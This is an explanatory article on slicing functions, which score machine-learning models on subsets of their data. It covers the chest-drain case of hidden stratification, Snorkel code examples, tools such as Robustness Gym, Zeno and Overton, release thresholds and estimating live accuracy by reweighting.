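# Slicing functions: monitoring and improving machine-learning models on subsets of their data

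## What a data slice is and why an average score hides weak ones

A data slice is a subset of a machine-learning model's inputs, usually sharing some describable property, on which people score the model separately. Examples include nighttime photographs for a car's object detector and X-rays of patients over 60 for a diagnostic model. Developers ordinarily test a model on examples held out from training and report one score for all of them. When they score by slice, they use the same test examples but report a separate score for each slice.

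A slicing function is a short program that takes an input and returns 1 if the input is in the slice and 0 if it is not. *Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a developer whose self-driving car fails to detect cyclists at night. The developer writes one function that tells night from day by the brightness of the pixels, and another that calls an existing bicycle detector. Neither function is exact (the first may classify a dark tunnel as night), and the approach allows for that.

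The support of a slice is the number of test examples in it. An error slice is a slice on which the model's error rate is well above its overall error rate. Many slices worth monitoring are not error slices, though some may become error slices later.

### The arithmetic of averages

Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, 50 of which form a slice. A model gets 96% of the other 950 items right and 60% of the slice. That makes 912 plus 30 correct answers, an average score of 94.2%. The slice contains 5% of the items but 20 of the 58 errors, more than a third.

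Suppose a new model gains one point on the other 950 examples and loses ten on the slice. Its average is 0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 50, or about 94.7%. A team that looks only at the average will prefer the new model, although it gets half of the slice wrong. In general, if a slice makes up a share *w* of the test set, a one-point gain everywhere else outweighs a loss of up to (1 − *w*)/*w* points on the slice. That is 19 points for a 5% slice and 99 points for a 1% slice, so a small gain elsewhere can hide almost any loss on a slice that small.

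A drop in score on a small slice may also be due to chance. In a slice of 50 items, each item is worth two points, so a ten-point drop comes from only five items.

Accuracy, the share of items that a model gets right, can mislead even within a single slice when the model is looking for something rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 street images show a cyclist, and that a detector flags 40 images, 30 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 97%, even though it misses 20 of the 50 images with cyclists. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 30/40, or 75%. Its recall, the share of images with cyclists that it flags, is 30/50, or 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 75 × 60 / (75 + 60), or 66.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs, so a detector that flagged every image would have an F1 of only about 9.5, with a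 recall of 100% and a precision of 5%.

Real models show the same pattern. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. It classified 87% of 22,281 test images correctly but found only 47% of the enlarged hearts.

### Hidden stratification: the chest-drain case

The best-known measured case of a good average hiding a weak slice comes from radiology. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) uses the term hidden stratification for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases which may affect a model's training, its measured performance and ultimately patient outcomes. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers several visually and clinically distinct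 kinds of tumour. If the test set records only the broad label, nobody can see that the model misses one kind.

Their main example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest cavity. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. The team took an existing neural network that reproduced a widely cited classifier for CXR-14, a public dataset of 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed the network's false positives and false negatives and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The dataset did not record drains, so a radiologist marked them in the test set, and the team scored the network separately on pneumothoraces with and without drains.

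Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. They also report recall at a threshold that wrongly flags half of the negative cases.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Recall at that threshold | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.94 | not given |
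| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

In the test set, 80% of pneumothorax cases had a drain, which is why the overall figure looked respectable. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated. Such a classifier is supposed to help the other 20%, and an untreated pneumothorax can kill. At the loose threshold, the network missed about 1% of the treated cases and 15% of the untreated ones.

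The precision gap deserves some caution because precision depends on how common a condition is in the group, and pneumothorax is presumably much more common among people with drains. AUC and recall do not depend on this, and their gaps fit the explanation that the network had partly learned to recognise the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that small untreated pneumothoraces are hard to see and radiologists often miss them too, so the shortcut may not account for the whole difference.

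The effect can also occur without a shortcut. On a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994, the same team found a recall of 98.1% over 643 fractures, but 91.1% on the 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% on the 38 that a radiologist had described as subtle. They also trained a network on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, a benchmark of everyday images, without using the five subclasses in each. Accuracy on the worst subclass could be more than 30 points below the average for its class. To test whether these differences were due to chance, they shuffled the subclass labels at random within each class, which reduced the variance between subclasses by 66% on average. When they removed three quarters of the dolphin pictures from training, accuracy fell by 4 points on marine mammals and by 14 on dolphins. From these experiments they conclude that a subset tends to have worse results when it is rare,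 is poorly labeled, has subtle distinguishing features, or lacks a feature that happens to go with the right answer elsewhere.

A radiologist found the drain problem by eye, which does not scale well, so the team also tried an automatic search. A neural network represents each input internally as a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and inputs that the network treats as similar tend to have embeddings that are close together. The team grouped the pneumothorax cases by their embeddings and found one cluster with many errors, in which 17% of patients had drains, and one with few errors, in which 84% did. The same procedure failed to separate the weak group in a dataset of bone and joint X-rays. Grouping cases this way is an early form of slice discovery, the automatic search for error slices that nobody has defined beforehand.

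The chest-drain problem persists in later models. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compares large pretrained medical models on small pneumothoraces. With only a simple classifier trained on top of their embeddings, most did well when a chest drain was present, but all performed at the level of random guessing when there was no drain.

A model can avoid this weakness. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial system trained on labels for 124 findings, including drains. On 2,557 X-ray studies, its AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and the results ruled out a drop of more than 0.05 for patients without drains. The corresponding author's address was at the vendor, but Oakden-Rayner was a co-author, which lends the result some weight. The evidence is limited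 because the test images came from the same population as the training images, and only 65 of the simple pneumothoraces had no drain. The largest drop was among patients who were not upright, the only tested group missing from the training labels, which is consistent with the idea that labelling a slice helps to protect it.

### Why people watch a slice

A slice may matter because errors there have serious consequences, because its members are owed equal treatment, or because a product depends on it. These reasons are easy to confuse, but they require different standards.

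When errors can cause serious harm, as in detecting cyclists or untreated pneumothorax, a slice should be judged mainly by how many errors people can tolerate rather than by comparison with the overall average. A slice can match the average and still be too dangerous. The kind of error also matters, since braking for a cyclist who isn't there is usually better than failing to brake for one who is.

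When the goal is equal treatment, the difference between groups is what matters, and a developer cannot dismiss a group because it is small. Bissoto and colleagues' heart classifier had an accuracy of 83% on Black patients against 87% overall, yet it detected 60% of their enlarged hearts against 47% overall. It also raised more false alarms among them. Whether Black patients were treated worse depends on the consequences of each kind of error, and a single score cannot show this. Often, scores for individual groups are not available at all. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved by the US regulator, the FDA, in which fewer than 4% provided information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% reported on age subgroups.

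A slice can also matter for commercial reasons. Chen and colleagues mention questions, which a dialogue system may need to handle well for the product to work. Nobody is hurt if it fails, and the owner is freer than a hospital to accept worse performance on one slice in exchange for better performance on another.

### From labeling functions to slicing functions

Slicing functions grew out of work at Stanford on the cost of labelling training data by hand. That work used weak supervision, which means training on labels from imperfect rules or models instead of careful hand labelling. In *Data Programming* (2016), Ratner, De Sa and colleagues proposed that experts write such rules as labeling functions, short programs that each vote on an input's class label or abstain. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes the team's later system, which includes a typical labeling function.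 If the word "causes" appears between a chemical and a disease in a sentence, the function votes "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease does. Otherwise it abstains.

Such votes are noisy and often conflict. Snorkel estimates each function's reliability from the pattern of agreements and disagreements, without seeing any correct answers, and weights the votes accordingly. Roughly, a function that often disagrees with several others that agree with each other is probably less reliable. If a function that is right 90% of the time votes yes and an independent one that is right 60% of the time votes no, and both classes are equally common, the probability of yes is 0.9 × 0.4 / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 86%. An ordinary model then trains on these probabilities.

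In 2019 the same group extended the idea from labels to subsets. A post by the Stanford AI Lab described slicing functions as a "new idea" alongside labeling functions and functions that generate altered copies of training examples, and *Building Training Sets with Snorkel* (2019), a talk at the programming-languages conference PLDI that June, presented the three together. A slicing function has nearly the same form as a labeling function, a few lines of code that capture what an expert knows, but it marks examples where the right answer matters instead of proposing what that answer is. Chen and colleagues meant slicing functions to give a model extra capacity for the slices its developers had chosen. Using them only to measure performance on each slice is a more modest application.

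Database researchers Chung, Kraska and colleagues pointed out in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) that practitioners often lack the expertise to name every weak slice in advance. They built Slice Finder, which searches a table's recorded features for weak slices. Hand-written slices cover only what somebody thought of, and few people would have thought of drains before the radiologist's audit.

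### The working loop

Working with slices is a repeated cycle of defining, measuring, checking, acting and measuring again. For the pneumothorax classifier, defining the slice means writing a function that returns 1 when an X-ray shows no chest drain. The images come with no record of chest drains, so the function has to call another model. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector trained for much the same purpose, with 97.1% accuracy on held-out images. Measuring means running the function over the test set, counting the support, and computing recall and precision both on the slice and overall.

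A low score on a slice needs checking before anyone spends money fixing it. The slice may have too few examples to tell a weakness from chance, or the slicing function may be selecting the wrong images, which looking at a few dozen of them will often reveal. It also helps to keep a holdout set of examples aside while people choose their slices, then check whether the weakness appears there too.

If it does, the team can collect more X-rays of untreated patients, label drains so the model learns to tell them from the disease, change the model, or decide not to use it on such patients. The second measurement has to cover the rest of the data as well as the repaired slice, because training a model on more examples from a weak subset can make it worse on others, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn.

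## Writing slicing functions

The open-source Python library Snorkel includes a package for defining slices, applying them to a dataset and scoring a model on each. The dataset is usually a table with one row per example and one column per attribute, such as its text or its pixels. A developer writes an ordinary function that takes one row and returns true or false, then registers it as a slicing function by putting a decorator, a line beginning with @, above it.

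### Three examples

The simplest rules look at text. This one captures sentences that contain the word "where":

```python
import re
from snorkel.slicing import slicing_function

@slicing_function()
def asks_where(x):
    return bool(re.search(r"\bwhere\b", x.text.lower()))
```

The two `\b` marks stand for word boundaries and are easy to leave out by mistake. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues print the rules they wrote for two language benchmarks, and many test only whether a string of letters occurs anywhere in the sentence. Their rule for "and" also captures sentences with "hand", and their rule for "or" captures sentences with "for". Their rule for negation compares a list of negative words with single letters instead of whole words, so as printed it would never capture anything. They report results for that slice, so the code they ran was presumably different.

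A rule can also read a recorded column, such as the hour at which a camera took a picture. If nobody recorded the hour, brightness can stand in for it:

```python
@slicing_function(resources={"threshold": 60})
def night(x, threshold):
    return x.pixels.mean() < threshold
```

Brightness here runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. The threshold of 60 is arbitrary, and a developer would choose a threshold by looking at images on either side of it. The `resources` setting passes the function any fixed values or objects it needs.

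The third kind of rule calls another model:

```python
@slicing_function(resources={"detector": detector})
def has_bicycle(x, detector):
    return "bicycle" in detector(x.pixels)
```

The detector is an existing model that returns the names of the objects it finds in an image. Chen and colleagues used an off-the-shelf detector to define nine slices of driving images, including slices for buses, benches and traffic lights. They counted an object as present when the detector gave it a probability above 0.5.

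### Applying the functions

Three more calls apply the functions and score the model:

```python
from snorkel.slicing import PandasSFApplier, slice_dataframe
from snorkel.analysis import Scorer

S = PandasSFApplier([night, has_bicycle]).apply(df)
night_images = slice_dataframe(df, night)
scores = Scorer(metrics=["accuracy"]).score_slices(S, golds, preds, probs)
```

The first call is to the applier, which runs every function on every row of the table `df`. Snorkel returns the results as a matrix with one row per example and one column per function. For five street images, it might look like this:

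| Image | night | has_bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Dark street with a cyclist | 1 | 1 |
| Dark street, empty | 1 | 0 |
| Tunnel at noon | 1 | 0 |
| Sunny street with a cyclist | 0 | 1 |
| Sunny street, empty | 0 | 0 |

The second call, `slice_dataframe`, returns only the rows that belong to one slice, so the developer can inspect them. The third call takes the matrix, the correct labels, and the model's predictions and probabilities, and returns the chosen metrics for the whole dataset and for each slice. The model makes its predictions only once, however many slices the developer defines.

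Snyk's *How to use the snorkel.analysis.Scorer function in snorkel* includes a small example from Snorkel's tests. The data are the numbers 5, 10, 19, 22 and 25, and the slicing function selects those below 20. The correct labels are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the model predicts 0 every time. Its accuracy is 0.6 overall (three of five correct) and about 0.67 on the slice (two of three).

Some slicing functions crash on certain inputs, such as a damaged image file. By default, a crash stops the run. With `fault_tolerant` switched on, the applier records −1 for that example and continues, and it can return a count of the failures. The count is worth checking because −1 means membership is unknown. If the damaged files all come from one old camera, treating them as outside the slice would drop that camera from the measurement.

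### Overlapping slices

An example may belong to several slices, as the first row of the table shows, or to none. The errors in different slices therefore do not add up to the total, and a single weakness in the model can lower the scores of two slices at once.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images were taken at night, 100 contain a bicycle, and 20 are in both groups. A model gets half of those 20 wrong and 5% of everything else. Its error rate is 9.5% on night images and 14% on bicycle images, which is above the overall 5.9% but far below the 50% on bicycles at night. To measure the error rate on the intersection, the developer has to define it as a separate slice, for instance by multiplying the two columns of the matrix. Doing this for every pair soon becomes impractical because ten slices have 45 pairs, many of them with hardly any examples.

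### Functions that cannot run in the live product

A slicing function only has to run on data the team has already stored, so it can take several seconds per image or use a patient's medical record. Chen and colleagues call a function non-servable if it is too slow or needs too much computing power to run while the product is in use, or if it depends on private data that the product cannot access. Their bicycle detector is an example, since a car may not have the time or computing power to run a second large model on every frame.

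This does not affect test-set scores, but it means the live product cannot identify a new input's slice unless the model has learned to predict slice membership, as Chen and colleagues' model does.

### What imperfect membership does to the measurement

A slicing function can capture examples that do not belong in the slice, such as the tunnel at noon, and miss examples that do.

Take the wrongly captured examples first. Suppose a function captures *N* examples, and a share *p* of them truly belongs to the slice. This share is the function's precision. Let the model's error rate be *e*<sub>in</sub> inside the true slice and *e*<sub>out</sub> outside it. The captured members then contribute *pN* × *e*<sub>in</sub> errors, and the captured outsiders contribute (1 − *p*)*N* × *e*<sub>out</sub>. Dividing the sum by *N* gives

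measured error = *p* × *e*<sub>in</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *e*<sub>out</sub>

If the error is 40% inside the slice and 10% outside it, and *p* = 0.6, the measured error is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28%. The real gap between the slice and everything else is 30 points, but the measured gap is 18, because the formula multiplies the gap by *p*. Improvements shrink by the same factor, so if a new model lowers the error inside the slice by ten points and changes nothing else, the measured error falls by only six.

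In practice, a team would usually compare the captured examples with those the function left out, which include some members of the slice. If these members make up a share *q* of the left-out examples, the measured gap is (*p* − *q*) × (*e*<sub>in</sub> − *e*<sub>out</sub>). For a rare slice, *q* is close to zero and barely changes the gap. In the example above, if 30 of 950 left-out examples belong to the slice, the measured gap falls from 18 points to about 17.

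The formula can also be solved for the true error. Someone who checks 50 captured examples and finds that 30 belong can estimate *p* at 0.6 and calculate the true error as (28 − 0.4 × 10) / 0.6 = 40%. The result is sensitive to the estimate of *p*. If *p* were 0.5, the true error would be 46%, and if it were 0.7, about 36%. Scoring the model on just the 30 confirmed members avoids the formula, but 30 examples give only a rough figure.

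All this assumes that captured members are as hard for the model as other members, and captured outsiders as hard as other outsiders, which is often false. A brightness rule captures tunnels and underexposed daytime photographs, which are probably harder than the average daytime image. If the model gets 30% of those wrong instead of 10%, the measured error rate is 36%. The formula also applies only to scores that are simple averages over examples, such as accuracy and error rate. For the model's recall, *p* has to be the share of true members among the captured positive examples, and the formula does not work for F1.

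Missed members can distort the measured error more than false captures can, and they are harder to notice. Suppose 100 test images show a cyclist at night, and the bicycle detector finds 60 of them, with no false captures. The model under test gets 12 of those 60 wrong, so the measured error is 20%. The bicycle is hardest to see in the other 40 images, and the model gets 28 of them wrong, so the true error is 40%. Because *p* is 1, checking the captured images would not reveal the problem. The risk is greatest when the slicing function relies on a model similar to the one under test, because the two are likely to fail on the same images.

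Finding missed members requires looking at examples that the function did not capture. This is slow for a rare slice. If 30 of 950 left-out images belong to the slice, a random sample of 100 will contain about three of them. It often takes less work to write a second function that works differently, such as one that uses a roadside sensor's records of cyclists, and look at the images on which the two functions disagree.

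### Robustness Gym and Zeno

Later tools built on the idea that people could define parts of an evaluation in code. *Robustness Gym* (Goel, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) presented a toolkit for language models that puts four kinds of test under one interface. Subpopulations are slices in the usual sense, such as film reviews under 50 words. Transformations alter existing examples in ways the model should handle, for instance by replacing words with synonyms. Adversarial attacks are alterations designed to make the model fail, such as adding a nonsense word to the end of a review. Evaluation sets are separate collections of examples, either existing datasets or newly written ones. The paper uses "slice" for the output of all four, so a slice in this sense may contain text that was never in the original test set.

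The toolkit splits the work into two steps. A CachedOperation computes information about each example, such as its grammatical structure, and stores it. A SliceBuilder then uses the stored information to assemble slices, so ten slices based on grammar need only one run of the parser. One ready-made builder takes a list of words, such as "her" and "she", and returns the examples that contain them. Another takes any scoring function and returns the examples whose scores fall in a chosen range, such as the 10% with the largest difference in length between two sentences. Whether an example falls in that 10% depends on the rest of the dataset, so it can be in the slice for one test set but not for another.

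Users can collect slices in a TestBench, which is versioned and records how each slice was made so that a colleague can reproduce it. Goel and colleagues had found that people rarely shared evaluation results. Of 3,301 models on the Hugging Face website in September 2020, only 6% came with any information about evaluation.

They tried the toolkit in a three-hour session with a member of the team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier at Salesforce. They could use an ordinary laptop because they only needed to send the classifier examples and read its answers. The team worried most about bias, but the classifier did no worse than average on slices defined by nine identity-related words. Its performance fell by as much as 18% on slices defined by topic, by 6% on simulated typing errors and paraphrases, and by 5% on a public dataset from elsewhere. Overall, it performed clearly worse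 on 12 of the 172 subpopulations they tested.

The session shows that a team can check many suspicions quickly once the rules are easy to write, and that the weakness may not be where the team expected it. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can use the toolkit, because one of its developers ran everything while the Salesforce employee watched, and only that employee rated its ease of use, giving it top marks. With 172 slices, a few will also look weak by chance. *Robustness Gym* broadened the range of tests more than it added new ones. *NL-Augmenter* (2021), a crowdsourced collection of 117 text transformations, points out that the toolkit depends on existing libraries for its transformations.

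*Zeno* (Cabrera, Fu and colleagues, 2023) began with interviews of 18 people who build machine-learning systems. Ten made special test sets to check for suspected failures. None of the ten used a standard tool, mainly because the available ones did not fit their data or models. The other eight wanted to test in more detail than they did. One company's product needed transcripts that included "um" and other filler words, so the company had to change its speech-to-text supplier after an update left them out.

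Zeno, the tool they built in response, works with text, images, audio and other data. Its users write four types of function: one runs the model, one computes a metric, one produces altered inputs, and one, marked `@distill`, adds a column to the table. For example, a `@distill` function might compute the loudness of each recording. Zeno displays the column as a bar chart. A user can drag across the quiet end to see the model's accuracy on those recordings, then save the selection as a slice.

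A slicing function can be split into a measurement, which a programmer writes, and a cut-off, which someone who may not program can choose. This makes it easier for a doctor or product manager to take part, and quicker to correct a poor cut-off. But a user who watches the model's score while moving the cut-off can easily settle on the value where the model happens to look worst.

In one of four case studies, a researcher audited a model that looks for lesions in patches of mammograms. The model was 80% accurate on 6,635 images, but the images had almost no recorded information to slice by. On the advice of medical imaging specialists, the researcher used an existing library to write dozens of `@distill` functions that measured properties such as grey levels. Filtering by these properties showed that the model did much worse on dense breast tissue, which human radiologists also find difficult.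 The researcher also found that many training patches showed only background and no breast, which had distorted the overall score. These are useful findings that the researcher had missed with earlier scripts. But Cabrera and colleagues helped set up the tool for each participant, watched each use it for an hour or less, and did not test whether the findings led to better models.

Zeno also lets users set a pass mark for a slice, such as an accuracy above 70%, and shows in red any model that falls short. Errors in slice membership can change whether a model passes. In the earlier example, the true accuracy on the slice was 60%, but the accuracy measured using a function with a precision of 0.6 would be 72%, so the model would pass.

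### Prompts, filters and lists

Slicing functions have changed most in the commercial platform of Snorkel AI, whose founding team includes Chen. The platform has moved towards evaluating large language models. Ratner and colleagues' open-source library remains available, but its latest release was version 0.10.0, in February 2024.

In Snorkel AI's *How data slices transform enterprise LLM evaluation* (2024), Chen says users can define a slice with regular expressions (patterns of characters), lists of related concepts, embeddings, or prompts to a language model. A shop with a chatbot could define slices for questions about shipping, products and payments. For the shipping slice, the prompt might be "Is this customer asking about a delivery? Answer yes or no." This prompt is a slicing function, and it can catch "my parcel never came", which a search for the word "shipping" would miss.

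The membership formula applies to prompts as it does to any other rule. However, if the provider updates the language model, the same prompt may capture different examples, so a slice's score can change even though the chatbot has not. A team can guard against this by fixing the language model's version and checking a sample of its answers by hand after any change. Language models can also propose slices that nobody had thought of.

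The platform's documentation describes fewer options than the 2024 article. According to the version 25.1 edition of Snorkel AI's *Using data slices*, users could assign examples to a slice one by one or write a slicing function, but only from templates for keywords and regular expressions. One sample function captured questions containing "appeal", "dispute" and similar words. Users could then correct the function's mistakes by hand, adding examples it had missed and removing those that did not belong. These corrections address both kinds of membership error if users check enough examples.

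By version 25.6, Snorkel AI had dropped slicing functions from this guide and described only how to assign examples directly. In the 25.11 edition, it added a way to filter the dataset on screen and save the result as a slice, and its *User Guide for Snorkel Flow 26.1* (2026) keeps the same wording. Slicing functions remain in the product, however, and Snorkel AI's *snorkelai.sdk.develop.Slice*, a reference page for programmers, still explains how to define one from a keyword template.

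All these editions of the guide state that slices cannot be used directly for model training. Unlike the slicing functions that Chen and colleagues designed for training, slices in the commercial product mostly help people find, review and score examples, and they affect the model only through what those people do next.

The move from functions to saved selections also makes slices harder to reuse. When the Stanford AI Lab introduced slicing functions, it listed among their benefits that people can reuse and modify code. A function can run on next month's data without further work, and a colleague can read it to see what the slice means. According to the newer guides, saving a filter creates a slice from the examples that match it, which suggests a fixed list. If so, somebody has to apply the filter again whenever new data arrive. Users also can't export a slice's definition from one project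 to another, so they have to rebuild the slice in each project.

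## Monitoring a deployed model slice by slice

After a product launches, users begin asking about new things and engineers replace the model, so a slice that did well at launch may do badly a year later. *Overton* (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2019) describes how Apple dealt with this using an internal system, also called Overton, for building, monitoring and improving models that work with text. By 2019 the system had been in use for more than a year, and products built on it had answered billions of queries in several languages.

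The paper's running example is a service that answers factual questions such as "how tall is the president of the united states?" Its engineers spend much of their time on small subsets of the queries. A feature used in only 0.1% of queries may be the one the company advertises, and a product commonly has hundreds of subsets that somebody cares about.

### Overton's schema and data file

Engineers give Overton two inputs, a schema and a data file. The schema lists the kinds of data the model receives and the tasks it performs. It rarely changes, and many services had kept the same one for over a year. The data file contains the examples and their labels, and engineers do most of their work there. They write no model code. Overton chooses a network design, trains the model and produces a deployable version.

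The 2020 conference version of *Overton* gives an example schema for the question-answering service. The inputs are the words of the query, the query as a whole, and the people, places and things that its words might refer to. The four tasks are to find each word's part of speech, the type of thing it refers to, what the question asks for, and which entity the question is about.

The data file has one record per line, and every label carries the name of its source. In the record for the question about the president, three sources disagree:

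| Task | First automatic source | Second automatic source | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the question asks for | President | Height | Height |
| Which entity it is about | U.S. state | President (the title) | United States |

Overton resolves such conflicts with Snorkel's methods, but these do not help if all the sources are wrong, as they seem to be in the second row. Ré and colleagues explain that the question in that row is about the person who holds the office. A team therefore needs more trustworthy labels for testing than for training, and at Apple people still checked the validation data by hand.

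### Tags, slices and reports

Engineers can tag any record. Some tags are standard, such as those that separate training data from test data, and engineers can add others, such as the date a label arrived. For each tag, Overton can report accuracy, precision and recall, or a confusion matrix, which counts how often the model mistakes one answer for another.

A tag by itself is used only for monitoring. If the engineer also declares the tag to be a slice, Overton gives the model a little extra capacity for the tagged examples and trains it to recognise similar examples, so live queries don't need tags. Most other tools would use "slice" for both kinds of subset. The distinction is useful because some subsets are worth measuring but make no sense as a guide for the model. For example, a report by label date can expose a bad batch of labels, but a live query has no label date.

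The reports use test sets that annotators and engineers select and maintain. A random sample of 1,000 queries would contain about one from a feature that accounts for 0.1% of traffic, so somebody has to collect such queries on purpose. The test set then no longer has the same mix as live traffic, and its average score no longer estimates how well the product works for users. The scores also change only when somebody changes the model or the test set, so if live nutrition questions become harder, the reports will not show it until somebody adds recent ones.

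Ré and colleagues' diagram of the process shows a report as a grid, with slices as rows and tasks as columns. This layout helps an engineer locate a fault. For example, if the model picks the right entity in nutrition questions but misunderstands what they ask for, the engineer knows which labels to examine first.

### The engineer's routine

To improve an existing feature, an engineer starts with the product's logs and uses separate tools to pick out a subset, such as nutrition questions. The engineer then works out what is wrong with the training labels, which may be too few, contradict each other or not cover some way of phrasing the question. To fix them, the engineer may order more labels from annotators, correct existing ones, write labeling functions or generate new examples. Overton then retrains the model, and the engineer checks the next report.

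A new feature has no logs, so the engineer invents examples. These become a slice, with tags that record how each one was made. Once real queries arrive, the engineer can add them and compare the two groups. Until then, a good score may mean only that the model handles the questions its developers imagined.

According to Ré and colleagues, engineers used to handle such cases by adjusting the training objective by hand or building a separate model for each, but with Overton they spend no time on either.

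### What Overton achieved

Ré and colleagues compare four products with the systems that Overton replaced:

| Team's resources | Reduction in errors | Share of training labels from weak supervision |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 80% |
| Medium | 82% | 96% |
| Medium | 72% | 98% |
| Low | 40% | 99% |

The paper's abstract gives a more modest improvement of 1.7 to 2.9 times fewer errors, although an 82% reduction means 5.6 times fewer. Molino and Ré (2021) later repeated the range of 40% to 82% in *Declarative Machine Learning Systems* and said the gains were in search and question answering. Ré helped build Overton, so this is not independent confirmation.

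These are large improvements in working products, but they do not show how much monitoring by slice contributed. The old systems were mixtures of neural networks and hand-written rules. Overton introduced slices at the same time as it changed the network design, trained one model on all the tasks together and combined labels in a new way. Ré and colleagues call the joint training critical. In a separate experiment, going from about 30,000 weakly labelled examples to a million raised quality by more than 12% on two tasks and by 5% on a third. They report no similar experiment with and without slices. For confidentiality, they give only relative figures, so a 65% reduction could mean going from 20% errors to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

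Ré and colleagues report, in a single sentence, that one production system improved by over 50 points of F1 on a slice of rare, complex disambiguations (queries in which a name could mean several things) with the same training data. They do not give the number of examples, the starting score or the number of training runs. On a rare slice, a jump of that size can come from very few examples. If a test set has ten positive cases, and a model with no false alarms goes from finding two to finding eight, its F1 rises from 33 to 89.

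Chen and colleagues make a similar claim in *Slice-based Learning*, which appeared in the same month and also has Ré as an author. They "anecdotally" report gains of up to 40 F1 points in production and cite the Overton paper, which gives a different number. Neither paper describes an experiment behind its figure. Chen and colleagues did measure gains on three benchmarks, and the largest slice gain on each was between 10.9 and 19 points.

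### Comparing two versions of a model

Overton did not keep track of model versions, which Ré and colleagues concede was probably an oversight. A team that wants to know whether an update has damaged a slice needs the old model, or at least its answers, as well as the new one. Suppose both versions answer the same 2,000 test questions:

| Slice | Questions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
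| People | 1,000 | 90% | 92% |
| Places | 700 | 88% | 91% |
| Nutrition | 200 | 85% | 79% |
| Ambiguous names | 100 | 70% | 71% |
| All | 2,000 | 87.8% | 89.3% |

The average rises by 1.5 points while nutrition falls by six, a net loss of 12 correct answers. The individual questions are worth checking, because the new model may have lost 12 correct answers and gained none, or lost 40 and gained 28. The first pattern is much less likely to be due to chance, and the 12 lost answers may have a common cause.

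The team has to test the old and new models on the same examples, with the same definition of the slice. If somebody has rewritten the slicing function or added harder test examples since the last release, the old score is no longer comparable and the team has to run the old model again.

A release rule turns such a comparison into a condition that a new model must meet. TensorFlow Model Analysis, a library for evaluating models, offers two kinds of threshold for this. A value threshold sets a fixed limit, such as an AUC of at least 0.7. A change threshold limits the difference or ratio between the new model's score and a baseline model's. The documentation's example uses both, with the change threshold allowing practically no fall in AUC, and calculates results for the whole dataset and by age. When a model fails, the output lists the failures by slice, with the threshold and the score.

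Fixed minimums and change thresholds catch different problems. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* describes a related pipeline in which the baseline is the latest model that passed. If the change threshold lets a slice lose up to one point per release, ten releases that each lose 0.9 points will all pass, and the slice will end up nine points worse. A fixed minimum would eventually catch this. It also works for the first release, when there is no earlier model and the pipeline ignores the change threshold.

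Strict rules on many small slices can also block harmless updates. If 20 slices each have a 10% chance of failing by bad luck, and the failures are independent, a rule that requires every slice to pass will block 88% of harmless updates. Teams would soon learn to override it. It makes more sense to let a drop in a few critical slices, such as cyclists at night, block a release automatically, and to have a person review a drop in any of the others.

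### Estimating live accuracy without labels

All these comparisons need labels, and live data usually arrives without them. A car's camera records thousands of street scenes a day, but nobody marks the cyclists. Slicing functions can run on unlabelled data, so a team can at least measure how common each slice has become. *Mandoline* (Mayee Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) uses these measurements to reweight the labelled test examples until their mix resembles live traffic, much as pollsters give more weight to groups underrepresented in their sample.

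Take a detector that is right on 95% of daytime images and 70% of night images:

| | Share of test set | Share of live traffic | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 95% |
| Night | 10% | 40% | 4 | 70% |

The test set is 90% daytime images and 10% night images, so the model's average accuracy on it is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%. Live traffic is 60% daytime and 40% night. To correct for the difference, each test image gets a weight equal to its slice's share of live traffic divided by its share of the test set. Each night image then counts four times and each daytime image two-thirds of a time, which gives an estimated live accuracy of 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70 = 85%. The error rate has doubled from 7.5% to 15%, although the model has not changed.

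In general, for *n* labelled examples,

estimated live accuracy = (1/*n*) × Σ *w*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) × *c*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *c*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is 1 if the model gets example *x*<sub>i</sub> right and 0 if not, and *w*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the weight of that example's slice pattern, which is the example's row of zeros and ones in the slice matrix. Two slicing functions give four patterns, such as "night, no bicycle", but ten give 1,024, and most of those would have few examples or none. Mandoline therefore builds the weight from a factor for each slice and for each pair of slices that the user marks as related, instead of counting each pattern separately. It adjusts these factors on half of the labelled data until the slices are about as common there as in live traffic, then calculates the accuracy on the other half. Users can also enter an estimate of how reliable each slicing function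 is.

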